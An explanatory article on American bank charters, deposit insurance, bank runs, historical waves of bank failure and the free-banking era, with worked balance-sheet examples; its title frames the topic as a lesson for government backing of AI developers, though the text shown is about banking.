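# Bank charters, deposit insurance and waves of bank failure in the United States, and what they suggest about government backing of AI developers

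## How American banks are chartered, insured and closed

A bank is a company that takes deposits from the public and lends most of the money. In the United States a company may do this only with a charter, which is a licence from a state or the federal government to operate as a bank. A federal agency, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), promises to repay depositors up to a limit if their bank cannot, and it takes over the banks that regulators close. Legislators have rewritten these arrangements many times in two centuries. The number of banks has also changed greatly, from about 30,000 in 1921 to roughly half as many twelve years later and 4,205 in the autumn of 2026. Economists study this record to learn how private firms behave when a government decides who may enter their business and bears part of the cost when they fail. People now ask the same question about companies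 that develop artificial intelligence.

### One small balance sheet

Suppose a bank has assets of 100: 5 in cash, 20 in government bonds and 75 in loans to households and firms. It owes its depositors 95. The remaining 5 is the owners' capital, which is what they would have left if the bank sold everything at its stated value and paid everyone it owed. It is not the same 5 that the bank holds in cash. Now some borrowers default, and the bank loses 6.

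| | Before | After a loss of 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Assets | 100 | 94 |
| Deposits | 95 | 95 |
| Owners' capital | 5 | −1 |

The bank is now insolvent: its assets are worth less than its debts. A loss of 6 percent on assets was enough because the assets were twenty times the capital. In good years, the same multiple turns a profit of 1 percent on assets into a 20 percent return on the owners' money. The FDIC (2026) reported that insured institutions earned 1.37 percent on their assets, at a yearly rate, in the second quarter of 2026. At that rate, the bank in the example would need more than four years to earn back its loss, even if it paid nothing to its owners. Many real banks start with more capital. The state-chartered banks of Wisconsin had a capital ratio of 10.64 percent in September 2026, according to WisBusiness' *DFI* (2026), about twice the figure used here.

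A bank can be solvent and still run short of cash. Suppose depositors ask for 15 in one morning from the healthy bank described earlier, which has assets of 100, including 5 in cash. Its assets still exceed its debts, but it cannot pay them all until it sells bonds or borrows, perhaps from the Federal Reserve, the central bank. An insolvent bank with 94 in assets against 95 in deposits, however, can keep paying withdrawals for years if few depositors ask for their money.

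A run is a rush by many depositors to withdraw at the same time because each fears being late. That fear is reasonable if the bank has only 94 to meet claims of 95, because early depositors are paid in full and the last ones bear the shortfall. A run can also ruin a sound bank. If depositors of the healthy bank demand 50, it can use its 5 in cash and sell its bonds for 20, but it must raise the other 25 by selling loans quickly. At 80 cents on the dollar, it must sell 31.25 of loans to raise 25, and the loss of 6.25 is more than its capital.

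Accounting blurs the line further, because banks can value many of their bonds at roughly the price they paid rather than the current market price. When interest rates rise, older bonds that pay less interest lose market value. EconoTimes' *Higher 10-Year Treasury Yield Leaves U.S. Banks With $486 Billion in Unrealized* (2026) put these paper losses at $486 billion at the end of September 2026, up from $326.7 billion three months earlier. Over the same period, the yield on ten-year government bonds rose from 4.44 to 5.29 percent. A bank gets its money back if it can hold the bonds until they mature, but takes the loss at once if it must sell them to pay departing depositors.

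### Two sources of charters

A charter permits a company to take deposits. In return, the bank must start with a minimum amount of capital, undergo regular examinations, and accept limits on what it may do and, for much of American history, on where it may have offices. Both the states and the federal government issue charters, an arrangement that dates from the Civil War. Before then, apart from two early federal experiments, banks got their charters from the states. In 1863 and 1864 Congress created a federal charter and a new Treasury office to issue it, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC). Congress wanted a uniform paper currency and buyers for its war debt, so it required the new national banks to back their notes with federal bonds. It then put a 10 percent tax on the notes of state banks, expecting those banks to switch to federal charters. Many did, but banks that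 relied on deposits and cheques did not need to issue notes, and state charters recovered within a few decades.

State charters are still more common than national ones. Of the 4,379 insured institutions in FDIC figures for the third quarter of 2025, the FDIC supervised 2,772, all of them state-chartered and outside the Federal Reserve System. (The Federal Reserve supervises state banks that join the System.) The two charters carry different powers. Under what lawyers call preemption, federal law overrides some state laws for national banks. *FDIC proposes faster merger reviews, preemption for state banks* (Sanneh, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the FDIC proposed extending preemption to certain things that state-chartered banks do outside their home state.

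In practice a new bank needs both a charter and deposit insurance, so its founders need at least two approvals. The FDIC changed its approval process in August 2026. According to Sanneh's *FDIC introduces contingent approval for de novo applicants* (2026), qualified applicants now get contingent approval within 120 days and then have a year to organise the bank before final approval.

### What insurance covers, and how a bank closes

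Deposit insurance covers up to $250,000 per depositor, per bank, per ownership category, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *United Fidelity Bank fails with $5.4B in deposits* (2026). An ownership category is the legal form in which someone holds an account, such as alone or jointly with a spouse. A person with $300,000 in a single account therefore has $50,000 uninsured, and could insure it by moving it to another bank. The insurance covers current accounts, savings accounts and certificates of deposit, but not shares or investment funds, even those bought at the bank.

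Banks fund deposit insurance through premiums. The FDIC's fund held $150.1 billion in the third quarter of 2025, or 1.40 percent of the deposits it insured, according to agency figures quoted by Crane Data. That implies insured deposits of about $10.7 trillion. Total domestic deposits were $18.1 trillion, so roughly 40 percent had no explicit cover. A fund of this size can absorb scattered failures but could not by itself repay depositors if a large part of the industry failed.

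The failure of United Fidelity Bank in Evansville, Indiana, shows the usual sequence. The bank was a federally chartered thrift, which is a savings bank or savings and loan association that takes deposits and lends mainly on homes. The OCC closed it on Friday, 27 November 2026, after judging that its condition was unsafe or unsound and that it would probably fail to pay its debts or meet depositors' withdrawals, according to Inquisitr's *First Citizens buys failed United Fidelity Bank at about $2.6 billion discount* (2026). Those grounds cover a shortage of cash as well as general weakness, and a regulator does not have to wait for capital to reach zero. The OCC then appointed the FDIC as receiver. A receiver takes control of the failed bank, sells its assets and pays its creditors in an order fixed by law. Depositors are paid before other lenders, and shareholders come last and usually get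 nothing.

The FDIC had a buyer ready. First-Citizens Bank & Trust of North Carolina agreed to take over substantially all of the deposits and assets, according to the FDIC's announcement, reprinted as The Highland County Press' *Indiana based United Fidelity Bank assets assumed by First-Citizens Bank*. Customers could write cheques and use their cards over the weekend, and the 22 branches were to reopen under the new owner on Saturday or Monday. The alternative is a payout, in which the FDIC sends insured depositors their money and gives uninsured depositors a claim on whatever the receivership recovers. 24/7 Wall St. advised customers with more than $250,000 to check their exposure, but the FDIC's announcement said that depositors would keep all of their funds, so it appears that no depositor lost money because of the insurance limit.

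At the end of September, United Fidelity had reported assets of about $5.9 billion and deposits of $5.4 billion, or about 92 of deposits for every 100 of assets. On paper, it had a better cushion than the bank in the example. Two months later the FDIC estimated that the failure would cost its insurance fund $1.83 billion, or 31 for every 100 of assets. First Citizens had bought the assets at a discount of about $2.6 billion. Part of that discount was the buyer's reward for taking on doubtful loans in a hurry, but most of it must mean that the assets were worth less than the books said by the time the OCC acted.

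State regulators close the banks they charter, and the FDIC acts as receiver. In October 2020, Florida's regulator closed First City Bank of Florida, which had been in financial difficulty since 2009. United Fidelity Bank took over its deposits, according to the FDIC's *United Fidelity Bank, fsb, Evansville, Indiana, Assumes All of the Deposits* (2020).

When the fund covers depositors' losses, they have no reason to run, but they also have no reason to care what the bank does with their money. Economists use the term moral hazard for the extra risk a party takes because someone else will bear part of the loss. In the small balance sheet, the owners can lose at most 5. If the bank makes a bet that loses 20, the other 15 falls on depositors, or on the fund that has promised to repay them.

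### Foundings, failures and mergers

The number of banks changes from one year to the next by simple arithmetic:

banks at the end of the year = banks at the start + foundings − failures − mergers

A few other banks leave by closing voluntarily or by selling themselves to an institution that the FDIC does not insure. The founding rate is the number of banks opened in a year divided by the number already open. The failure rate is the share of banks that fail in a year. Mergers should be counted separately from failures, because depositors and the insurance fund usually lose nothing when a healthy bank absorbs another.

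Failures accounted for little of the fall in the number of American banks in 2025. FRED's *Income and Expense* (2026), from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, lists 4,487 insured institutions at the end of 2024 and 4,336 a year later, a fall of 151. Only two banks failed in 2025, a rate of about 0.04 percent. In the third quarter the total fell by 42. According to the FDIC, as quoted by Crane Data, 38 of those institutions merged or consolidated with other banks and four sold themselves to uninsured institutions. Seven more banks had failed by 27 November 2026, the most since eight failed in 2017, according to EconoTimes' *Seven U.S. Banks Had Failed by Nov. 27, Highest Since 2017* (2026). That is still a failure rate of only 0.16 percent.

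A failure rate counts banks regardless of size. One of the seven, Kentland Federal Savings and Loan, was the smallest standalone bank in the country, with assets of $3.7 million (Sanneh, 2026, *Smallest standalone bank in America fails*). It counts as much in the rate as United Fidelity, which was about 1,600 times larger. The fund's expected loss on Kentland was $1.2 million, almost the same fraction of assets as at United Fidelity.

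Any rule that affects how often banks are founded, fail or merge also changes what sort of bank is left, even if no banker changes behaviour. Suppose a country has 100 cautious banks, of which 1 percent fail each year, and 100 risky ones, of which 5 percent fail. With no foundings or mergers, about 82 cautious and 36 risky banks remain after twenty years, so 70 percent of the survivors are cautious. If government help for weak banks cuts the risky banks' failure rate to 2.5 percent, about 60 of them survive, and the cautious share is only 58 percent. Entry rules have a similar effect. A high minimum capital requirement keeps out small founders, and a ban on branches leaves a country full of banks that each depend on one town. Researchers who look only at the banks that still exist can easily mistake this sorting for a change in how bankers think.

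### The number of banks since the 1860s

Counts from before the FDIC existed are rough, and accurate only as round figures. Compilers disagreed about whether to include private banks and savings banks, and early tallies missed many small state banks. The series also has a break in the 1980s, because modern totals include thrifts, while many older ones cover commercial banks (the ordinary lenders to business) with few or no thrifts.

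| Date | Number of banks | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 1866 | about 2,000 | national and known state banks |
| 1900 | more than 12,000 | national and state banks |
| 1921 | about 30,000 | national and state banks |
| End of 1933 | about 15,000 | national and state banks |
| 1984 | about 14,500 | commercial banks |
| 1984 | about 18,000 | commercial banks and thrifts |
| September 2005 | 8,854 | all FDIC-insured institutions |
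| December 2010 | 7,658 | all FDIC-insured institutions |
| December 2020 | 5,001 | all FDIC-insured institutions |
| September 2026 | 4,205 | all FDIC-insured institutions |

The number of banks rose for more than fifty years, most steeply after 1900. Failure waves, which are runs of years with a failure rate far above normal, barely reduced it. Several hundred banks closed in the panic of 1893, but new banks soon more than replaced them. The number began to fall in 1921. From then until 1929, about 5,700 banks suspended business, and another 9,000 or so did from 1930 to 1933, about 4,000 of them in 1933 alone. More than a fifth of the banks open at the start of 1933 suspended business that year, compared with 0.16 percent in 2026. Suspensions overstate failures somewhat, because some of these banks reopened.

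Federal deposit insurance began in 1934, and the number of commercial banks stayed between about 13,000 and 15,000 until the mid-1980s. In most years from the mid-1940s to the mid-1970s, fewer than ten insured banks failed. In the next wave of failures, from 1980 to 1994, about 1,600 banks and 1,300 thrifts failed. Nearly 500 institutions failed in another wave from 2008 to 2013. Only five banks failed in 2023, but three of them together had more than $500 billion in assets.

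The number of banks has fallen since the 1980s by much more than these failures can explain, and most of the decline came from mergers. It has continued in both calm and bad years. FDIC's *Statistics at a Glance* lists 7,540 commercial banks and 1,314 savings institutions in September 2005. By the end of 2020, there were 4,374 commercial banks and 627 savings institutions, according to FDIC's *Quarterly Banking Profile*. The decline continued in 2026, from 4,278 institutions in the first quarter (FDIC, 2026) to 4,238 in the second and 4,205 in the third.

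Between 2010 and 2020, the number of banks fell by a third, but their total assets grew from $13.3 trillion to $21.9 trillion, and average assets per bank rose from $1.7 billion to $4.4 billion. Very few banks are close to the average size. In the third quarter of 2025, according to the FDIC, five large international banks held 26 percent of all assets, and 955 agricultural banks, more than a fifth of the institutions in the country, held a little over 1 percent.

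## Why banks fail: bad loans and runs

Deposit insurance is meant mainly to stop runs. How much good that does depends on how many failed banks would have survived without a run. If runs destroy sound banks, an insurer can save those banks at little cost, but if runs mostly bring down banks that have already lost their depositors' money, insurance saves few of them and someone still has to bear the loss.

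### A run on a sound bank

*Bank Runs, Deposit Insurance, and Liquidity* (Diamond and Dybvig, 1983) introduced the standard model of a bank that fails although nothing is wrong with its assets. *Banks and Liquidity Creation* (Diamond, 2007) illustrates the model with small numbers. In its example, a hundred people have $1 each. They can put it into an investment that pays $2 for certain after two periods but returns only the original $1 if they withdraw after one. Each person has a one-in-four chance of needing the money early, and finds out only after investing. Nobody else can observe that need, so no insurer can write a policy against it.

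In Diamond's example, people who invest alone get $1 if they need the money early and $2 if they can wait. A bank can pool their money and offer $1.28 early or about $1.81 late. The bank's average payment is lower, $1.68 against $1.75, but cautious people prefer the bank because it pays more when they would otherwise have least. Diamond measures a person's satisfaction as 1 − 1/c, where c is the amount they can spend. By that measure, expected satisfaction is 0.375 for the lone investor and 0.391 for the depositor.

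The bank can keep its promise if only the 25 people who need cash withdraw early. It pays them $32 and leaves $68 invested, which grows to $136, enough to pay $1.81 to each of the other 75. If n people withdraw early, each person who waits gets 2(100 − 1.28n)/(100 − n) dollars.

| Early withdrawals | Paid out early | Left invested | Payment to each person who waits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | $32.00 | $68.00 | $1.81 |
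| 50 | $64.00 | $36.00 | $1.44 |
| 60 | $76.80 | $23.20 | $1.16 |
| 70 | $89.60 | $10.40 | $0.69 |
| 79 or more | $100.00 | nothing | nothing |

A depositor who doesn't need cash compares the last column with $1.28. She does better by waiting if she expects at most 56 people to withdraw, and by withdrawing if she expects more. Either expectation can be self-fulfilling. If everyone expects calm, 25 people withdraw and the bank survives. If everyone expects a run, all 100 try to withdraw, about 78 of them collect $1.28, and the rest get nothing, even though the bank's investment is riskless.

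A run requires a large rise in the number of withdrawals depositors expect, from 25 to 57, so it needs a trigger that nearly everyone sees. Diamond's example is a newspaper story about the bank's poor performance. Even readers who know the story is false have reason to withdraw if they think others will believe it. A bank could rule out runs by promising only $1 for early withdrawals, but then its depositors would do no better than by investing alone.

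Diamond and Dybvig considered two remedies, suspending payments and government deposit insurance. The bank can suspend payments after the first 25 withdrawals, which assures everyone else that the remaining $68 will stay invested. This works well if the bank knows how many people will need cash. If the number varies, suspension turns away some who do need it, and a government insurer with the power to tax can do better. In the numerical example, which contains no bad loans, the insurer never pays anything because its promise removes the reason to run.

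### A run on a bank that is losing money

Diamond and Dybvig trace an older account of runs to the economist Irving Fisher in 1911. In Fisher's account, depositors withdraw to cut their losses because the bank's assets no longer cover its debts. *Bank Failures*, a review of the evidence by Correia, Luck and Verner (2026), fits both accounts into one simple model.

Take the small bank described earlier, with 25 in cash and bonds, 75 in loans and 95 in deposits. After it has paid out all its cash and bonds it still owes 70, so it is solvent if its loans eventually bring in 70 of their 75, or 93.3 cents on the dollar. Now suppose that a run closes the bank, and that a receiver collects 5 percent less on the loans than the bankers would have. The loans must then be worth at least 98.2 cents on the dollar for the remaining depositors to get all their money back. In general, for deposits D, cash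 and bonds C, loans L and a share ρ of loan value lost in receivership:

- the bank is solvent if each dollar of loans is worth at least (D − C)/L;
- it is safe from a self-fulfilling run if each dollar is worth at least (D − C)/((1 − ρ)L).

If a bank's loans are worth less than 93.3 cents per dollar of face value, the bank will fail whatever its depositors do, and a run affects only the timing. If the loans are worth more than 98.2 cents, depositors have no reason to join a run. Between these values, a run can destroy a bank that would otherwise have survived. The size of this range depends on ρ, the share of loan value lost in receivership. If ρ is 10 percent, the upper limit rises to 103.7 cents, and even loans that repay their full face value do not rule out a run. Early liquidation in Diamond's example costs half of the investment's final value, which is why a run can endanger even a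 sound bank.

Itay Goldstein and Ady Pauzner refined the theory in 2005 by giving each depositor slightly different information about the bank. In their model, runs happen whenever the value of the loans falls below a threshold inside the middle range, rather than at random. Panic therefore destroys banks that are weak but still solvent.

Researchers can check where these theories differ. If runs come at random, a bank's accounts should do little to help predict its failure, but they should be useful if runs happen only when a bank has some weakness. If the weak banks were already insolvent, their receivers should have collected much less than the banks owed.

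### Failed banks from 1863 to 2024

In *Failing Banks*, Correia, Luck and Verner (2025) checked this on the balance sheets of 37,361 banks, of which 5,120 failed. Their data cover national banks from 1863 to 1941 and all commercial banks from 1959 to 2024. For the years before 1935, they count a bank as failed only if the Comptroller of the Currency appointed a receiver, which leaves out banks that briefly suspended payments and reopened. The early data also leave out state-chartered banks, whose records are patchier. This gap matters because national banks' share of the market fell from about 80 percent in the 1870s to about 45 percent in the 1930s.

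About 19 percent of the national banks that existed between 1863 and 1934 failed, compared with 13 percent of the commercial banks that existed between 1935 and 2023. The average yearly failure rate in the data fell from about 0.8 percent in the early period to 0.3 percent after 1959.

Most of these banks declined slowly. In the later period, bad loans rose by 10 percentage points as a share of all loans in the five years before failure, and capital fell by 8 percentage points as a share of assets. Before 1934, banks did not have to write down bad loans promptly, but failing banks still saw their retained profits shrink for years before they failed, and they accumulated property from defaulted borrowers. The trouble often began with fast growth. Across the whole period, the average failing bank's assets grew by 34 percent after inflation between the tenth and third years before failure, and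 then shrank.

Failing banks also came to depend on expensive funding. Ordinary current accounts cost a bank little, and customers seldom move them. Fixed-term deposits and loans from other financial institutions cost more, and their providers watch risk more closely. In the modern data, a failing bank's reliance on such funding rose by 18 percent of its assets in its last decade. Before 1934, deposits began to fall only about two years before failure, and the bank replaced them almost one for one with costlier borrowing, which reduced its profits further.

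A few ratios from published accounts predict bank failure fairly well. Correia and colleagues looked at banks in the worst 5 percent for both solvency and reliance on costly funding. Of these, 27 percent failed within three years, both before 1934 and after 1959. Among all banks, the three-year failure rate was 2.5 percent in the earlier period and 1 percent in the later one.

They then measured how well a statistical model could rank banks by risk. The score is the chance that the model gave a higher risk to a randomly chosen bank that failed within a year than to one that did not, so random guessing would score 0.5. Their full model scored 0.86 for 1863 to 1934 and 0.95 for 1959 to 2024, and nearly as well when it used only information available at the time. A forecaster who accepted false alarms on 10 percent of healthy banks would have caught 67 percent of the failures in the early period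 and 92 percent in the modern one. But failure is rare, so most alarms in the early period would have been false. Of 1,000 banks in a typical year, about 8 would fail, and the forecaster would catch 5 of them and wrongly flag 99 healthy banks.

Runs were common from 1880 to 1934, when the average failing bank lost 14 percent of its deposits between its last published accounts and its closure, and a quarter lost more than 20 percent. From 1993 to 2024 the average loss was 2.5 percent. Correia and colleagues counted any loss above 7.5 percent as a run. Their model predicted failures with runs about as well as it predicted failures in general, which is evidence against the idea that runs destroyed healthy banks at random.

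It also suggests that depositors were not watching their banks closely. The banks' accounts were public, and depositors stood to lose a third of their money. Yet in more detailed versions of the model, almost half of the banks that failed before deposit insurance had a predicted risk of failing within three years of more than 20 percent in the year before they closed. Market discipline, the pressure that depositors and lenders put on a risky bank by demanding higher interest or withdrawing their money, seems to have worked late even without insurance.

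### What receivers recovered

Good predictions show that failing banks were weak, but not whether they were insolvent or merely in the middle range where a run can cause failure. To find out, Correia and colleagues examined receivers' records. Before 1935, receivers collected an average of 52 percent of the stated value of a failed bank's assets, and they collected more than 75 percent in only 8 percent of cases. The researchers' 2026 review reports that these collections covered, on average, 75 percent of what the banks owed, and 72 percent at banks that had suffered runs.

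A low recovery does not prove that a bank was insolvent before it closed, because closing a bank can itself destroy value. The receiver may be worse than the banker at getting borrowers to pay, and the bank loses its charter value, which is the worth to its owners of future profits. Suppose a failed bank had stated assets of 100 and debts of 70, and the receiver collected 52. If receivership destroyed nothing, the bank was 18 short. If receivership destroyed a fifth of the assets' value, they had been worth 65 beforehand, and the bank was still insolvent. Adding a charter value of 10 percent of that 65 brings the total to 71.5. On those assumptions, the bank was just solvent, and a run could have caused its failure.

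Nobody can observe either loss directly, so Correia and colleagues repeated this calculation for every failed bank under a range of assumptions.

| Assumed loss in receivership | Assumed charter value | Failed banks that were insolvent anyway | Failures with a run on a solvent bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 81% | under 8% |
| 5% | 5% | 68% | 13% |
| 10% | 10% | 54% | 22% |

The remaining banks were solvent on these assumptions but closed without a large loss of deposits. If both losses were 20 percent, the share that were insolvent anyway would fall to 31 percent, so the conclusion depends on how much value closure destroyed. In the version published in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics*, Correia, Luck and Verner (2026) write that most failed banks subject to runs were insolvent, "barring large value destruction of receiverships".

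The destruction was probably modest. Receivers needed permission from a court and from the Comptroller to sell assets, and the median receivership lasted six years, so they had little need to sell in a hurry. Estimates of charter value run from zero to 20 percent, and banks that had lost money for years were probably near the bottom of that range. The Comptroller's staff also assessed each bank's assets when it closed. They rated only 36 percent as good, 47 percent as doubtful and 18 percent as worthless, and these ratings closely predicted later recoveries. That match is weaker evidence than it looks, because the same office appointed the receivers who collected on the assets.

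Studies of failed banks also miss any bank that suffered a run and survived. In *Bank Runs With and Without Bank Failure*, Correia, Luck and Verner (2026) used language models to search historical newspapers and identified 3,984 runs on individual banks between 1863 and 1934. Most did not end in failure. After a run, 59 percent of the weakest tenth of banks failed, while the strongest tenth seldom did. The closest match to the Diamond and Dybvig story is a set of 53 runs on national banks that newspapers attributed to false rumours or confusion. Only 11 percent of those banks failed, about six in all, and they were weak or fraudulent. Six banks are too few to settle much alone, but the result fits the rest of the evidence.

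Strong banks had ways to survive runs. Owners and other investors put in new money, sometimes as publicly as possible, and other banks lent to them. In 28 percent of the runs that did not end in failure, the bank temporarily suspended payments, much like Diamond and Dybvig's first remedy. Local clearinghouses, associations of banks that settled payments among themselves, sometimes lent to a member or examined its books and vouched for it.

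### The panics of 1930 to 1933

The Depression's wave of bank failures, the worst in American history, is the hardest case for this view. In *A Monetary History of the United States* (1963), Milton Friedman and Anna Schwartz argued that many of these banks were solvent and failed because of runs. As people exchanged deposits for cash, the money supply shrank and the Depression deepened. Friedman and Schwartz saw a turning point in December 1930, when the Bank of United States in New York, which Friedman later called a "perfectly good bank", became the largest American bank to have failed up to that time.

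Later researchers disagreed. According to a review by Correia and colleagues, the Bank of United States had grown very fast in the 1920s, lent heavily on property as prices fell, lent to its own insiders and used fraud to hide its condition. Examiners knew of these problems well before it closed. In 1984, Eugene White found that the banks that failed in the 1930 crisis had less capital than those that survived, and he traced much of their trouble to bad farm loans made in the 1920s.

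Charles Calomiris and Joseph Mason made the most detailed case against panic as the main cause of bank failures. In 1997 they studied Chicago in June 1932, when depositors ran on strong and weak banks alike. Before the panic, the banks that failed had lower market values and higher borrowing costs than those that survived, and examiners had recorded their bad assets. Calomiris and Mason concluded that the panic had not caused any solvent bank to fail. In 2003 they studied the Depression as a whole and found that most failing banks had visible weaknesses, and that panics mainly made them fail sooner.

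Comparisons of this kind explain which banks failed better than they explain why so many were weak at once. A bank could be insolvent in 1932 because property and farm prices had collapsed, and those prices had fallen partly because thousands of other banks had already closed and stopped lending. Friedman and Schwartz could accept all of Calomiris and Mason's findings about Chicago and still hold that earlier panics had helped ruin the banks there.

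In the Comptroller's list of causes, runs or shortages of cash account for fewer than 20 of more than 2,000 national bank failures, but the list is patchy from 1929 and has nothing for 1932 and 1933. Richardson (2007) used Federal Reserve records from the time that classified bank suspensions by cause from 1929 to 1933, including those of state banks. Bad assets were the main source of trouble in these records, but shortages of cash mattered more than they had in most other periods, particularly during the panics.

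*Failing Banks* also shows that the Depression was unusual. Failing national banks lost an average of 21 percent of their deposits between 1929 and the national bank holiday of March 1933, when the government closed every bank in the country. More banks failed from 1930 to 1933 than their earlier accounts suggested would fail. In slides from April 2025, Correia, Luck and Verner reported that an earlier version of their model, using only information available at the time, scored 0.72 for the Depression, compared with 0.89 for 1914 to 1928.

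Further evidence that cash mattered comes from Mississippi, which was split between the Atlanta and St. Louis Federal Reserve districts. The Atlanta Fed lent freely to banks under pressure, while the St. Louis Fed was more reluctant. Richardson and William Troost found in 2009 that significantly fewer banks suspended operations on the Atlanta side, especially during the panic of 1930, and that business recovered sooner there. If all the troubled banks had been hopelessly insolvent, loans could have delayed their closure but would probably not have sped up the recovery.

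The final panic, in early 1933, may have had a different cause. The financial historian Barrie Wigmore, cited in a Cato Institute critique of Diamond and Dybvig, described it as a run on the dollar. On this account, people expected Franklin Roosevelt to devalue the currency once he became president, so they withdrew money from banks they thought were sound to get gold. Deposit insurance would not have calmed them, because it pays in dollars.

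Overall, the evidence favours Calomiris and Mason's account of which banks failed, but Friedman and Schwartz's account probably helps explain how many failed.

### What insurance could have saved

Based on the figures for national banks before 1935, deposit insurance that only stopped runs would have saved between 8 and 22 of every 100 banks that failed. The share was probably higher in the Depression. The other banks were already insolvent or closed without a run, and insurance could at most have delayed their failure.

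Insurance also protects depositors from losses, which a count of failures doesn't measure. Before federal insurance, depositors lost money in 81 percent of national bank failures, and on average they lost 34 percent of their claims. In the first year they received only about 35 percent of what the bank owed them. Insurance only moves that loss to the fund, but the protection is valuable to households because few can judge a bank's loans or spread their savings over a dozen banks.

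Runs also do some damage when the bank survives. In the newspaper study, surviving banks' deposits and loans shrank by about 7 percent of their earlier assets, and the effect lasted more than four years. Most of this decline was at weak banks. Runs on weak banks reduced a measure of local manufacturing by about 5 percent, while runs that began with false rumours had no significant effect on the local economy. In a 2021 study of 46 countries, Matthew Baron, Emil Verner and Wei Xiong found that credit and output fell sharply when banks suffered heavy losses, even when depositors did not run.

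These benefits have a downside, because runs also closed insolvent banks, even if late. In the modern data, insured deposits instead flowed into failing banks during their last five years. Depositors can still withdraw large uninsured deposits quickly, as they did at Silicon Valley Bank in 2023, but supervisors now decide when most failing banks close. Correia, Luck and Verner (2025) found in *Supervising Failing Banks* that stricter supervisors during the 2008 financial crisis made banks admit more of their losses and closed them sooner. This lowered the FDIC's costs but could also reduce lending.

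## How charter rules governed the founding of banks

Supervisors can reduce the cost of bank failures by closing weak banks early. Chartering officials can act sooner by refusing to charter banks that look likely to fail, but each refusal also protects existing banks from a competitor. Since 1837, American law has shifted several times between letting almost anyone found a bank and letting almost no one do so.

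### Free banking, 1837 to 1863

In the early nineteenth century, people who wanted to open a bank usually had to persuade their state legislature to pass a special act. Free banking laws replaced this with fixed terms, and anyone who met them could open a bank. Michigan passed the first such law in 1837, New York and Georgia followed in 1838, and eighteen states had one by 1860. "Free" referred only to this open entry, as the laws still set a minimum capital, limited each bank to one office and dictated how it backed the banknotes it issued.

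That money consisted of notes, which the bank promised to exchange for gold or silver coin on demand. To obtain notes, a bank deposited bonds, usually state government bonds, with a state official. It kept the interest on the bonds as long as it honoured its notes. If it refused coin to even one noteholder and did not pay within a short grace period, the official closed it, sold the bonds and divided the proceeds among the noteholders.

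Dwyer (1996), in *Wildcat Banking, Banking Panics, and Free Banking in the United States*, describes how a founder could do this with little money. Someone with $5,000 could borrow more, buy bonds, exchange them for notes, spend the notes on more bonds, and carry on until there were enough notes to repay the loan. The finished bank might look like this:

| Assets | | Debts and capital | |
|---|---|---|---|
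| Bonds held by the state | $50,000 | Notes | $50,000 |
| Loan to the owner | $45,000 | Owner's capital | $50,000 |
| Coin | $5,000 | | |

If the bonds paid 6 percent, the owner collected $3,000 a year on an investment of $5,000. Most of the bank's capital was only the owner's promise to pay.

Now suppose the market price of the bonds falls by a fifth, to $40,000. The state requires the bank to deposit another $10,000 of bonds or withdraw $10,000 of notes. The bank has $5,000 in coin and a loan to an owner who may be unable to repay it. If the bank cannot make up the difference, the state closes it and noteholders get 80 cents on the dollar, plus whatever they can win by suing the owner. Noteholders who foresee this have good reason to demand coin before that happens. Banks in the same state also tended to hold the same bonds, so a fall in price threatened many of them at once.

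Historians long blamed the failures on a kind of fraud called "wildcat" banking. In their account, swindlers opened banks in places so remote that only wildcats lived there, which made the notes hard to redeem, and then disappeared with whatever the notes had bought. The best anecdotes come from Michigan, where state commissioners inspected one bank's nine boxes of coin and found one full of half dollars and eight with a layer of silver over lead, nails or broken glass. Michigan had nine banks in January 1837, forty in February 1838 and nine again by September 1839.

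In *The Free Banking Era*, Rockoff (1974) worked out when such a swindle would pay. If a state accepts bonds at $100 that cost only $90 in the market, a founder can issue $100 of notes against them, spend the notes, keep the $10 difference and let the bank fail. Michigan accepted mortgages at face value, so a founder could mortgage worthless land and have friends certify that it was valuable. Michigan had also excused banks from paying out coin during a national crisis. Minnesota later accepted railroad bonds at 95 percent of face value when they were almost worthless. Dwyer reports that later research on state laws found this kind of overvaluation only in New York from 1838 to 1840, though Minnesota's railroad bonds look like another case.

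In *New Evidence on the Free Banking Era*, Rolnick and Weber (1983) used state auditors' reports for four states to find out how common bank failure was. They counted a bank as failed only if its noteholders got less than face value.

| State | Free banks | Closed by 1863 | Failed, where records survive | Average years in business | Loss per dollar of a failed bank's notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
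| New York | 449 | 160 | 34 of 445 | 7.9 | 26 cents |
| Wisconsin | 140 | 79 | 37 of 140 | 4.3 | 24 cents |
| Indiana | 104 | 89 | 24 of 77 | 2.0 | 11 to 15 cents |
| Minnesota | 16 | 11 | 9 of 16 | not estimated | 71 cents |

Most of the banks that closed had paid their noteholders in full. Rolnick and Weber estimated that noteholders in these states lost about $1.6 million in total over the whole period. Rockoff estimated losses of $1.85 million for all free-banking states up to 1860, more than half of it in Michigan. That total was less than noteholders would have lost from 2 percent inflation in 1860. The Michigan figure may be too high. Rolnick and Weber found an official report from January 1839 on more than twenty Michigan banks in liquidation, and the commissioners expected all but two to cover their notes.

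New York supplied two-thirds of the banks in the four states, which pulls down the average failure rate. Outside New York, 30 percent failed. Dividing failures by the banks' total years in business gives an annual failure rate of roughly 1 percent in New York, about 6 percent in Wisconsin and at least 11 percent in Indiana. *Free Bank Failures* (Jaremski 2010), which used balance sheets from nearly every bank of the time, found that almost 30 percent of 872 free banks failed.

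Falling bond prices explain most of these failures better than fraud does. Rolnick and Weber (1982), in *A New Explanation for Free Bank Failures*, found that most occurred while bond prices were falling. In May 1854 Ohio passed a ban, effective that October, on small notes from other states. Holders returned Indiana's notes for redemption, and the price of Indiana bonds, which made up about two-thirds of the backing for the banks' notes, fell by about 10 percent in two months. In 1861 the Civil War sharply reduced the price of the southern bonds that Illinois and Wisconsin banks held. Over the next two years, 87 percent of Illinois's free banks and 47 percent of Wisconsin's closed. Dwyer attributes much of that gap to Wisconsin's decision to let its banks suspend coin payments together.

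The rule meant to stop wildcat banking may have made this disaster worse. After 1840, states generally valued a bond at the lower of its face value and its market price. A safe bond with a face value of $100 might cost $110 and still support only $100 of notes. Bankers therefore had a reason to prefer bonds that sold near face value, which tended to come from riskier states. Jaremski also concluded that the bond-backed notes were the underlying problem, but found that a bank could protect itself by making more loans and issuing fewer notes.

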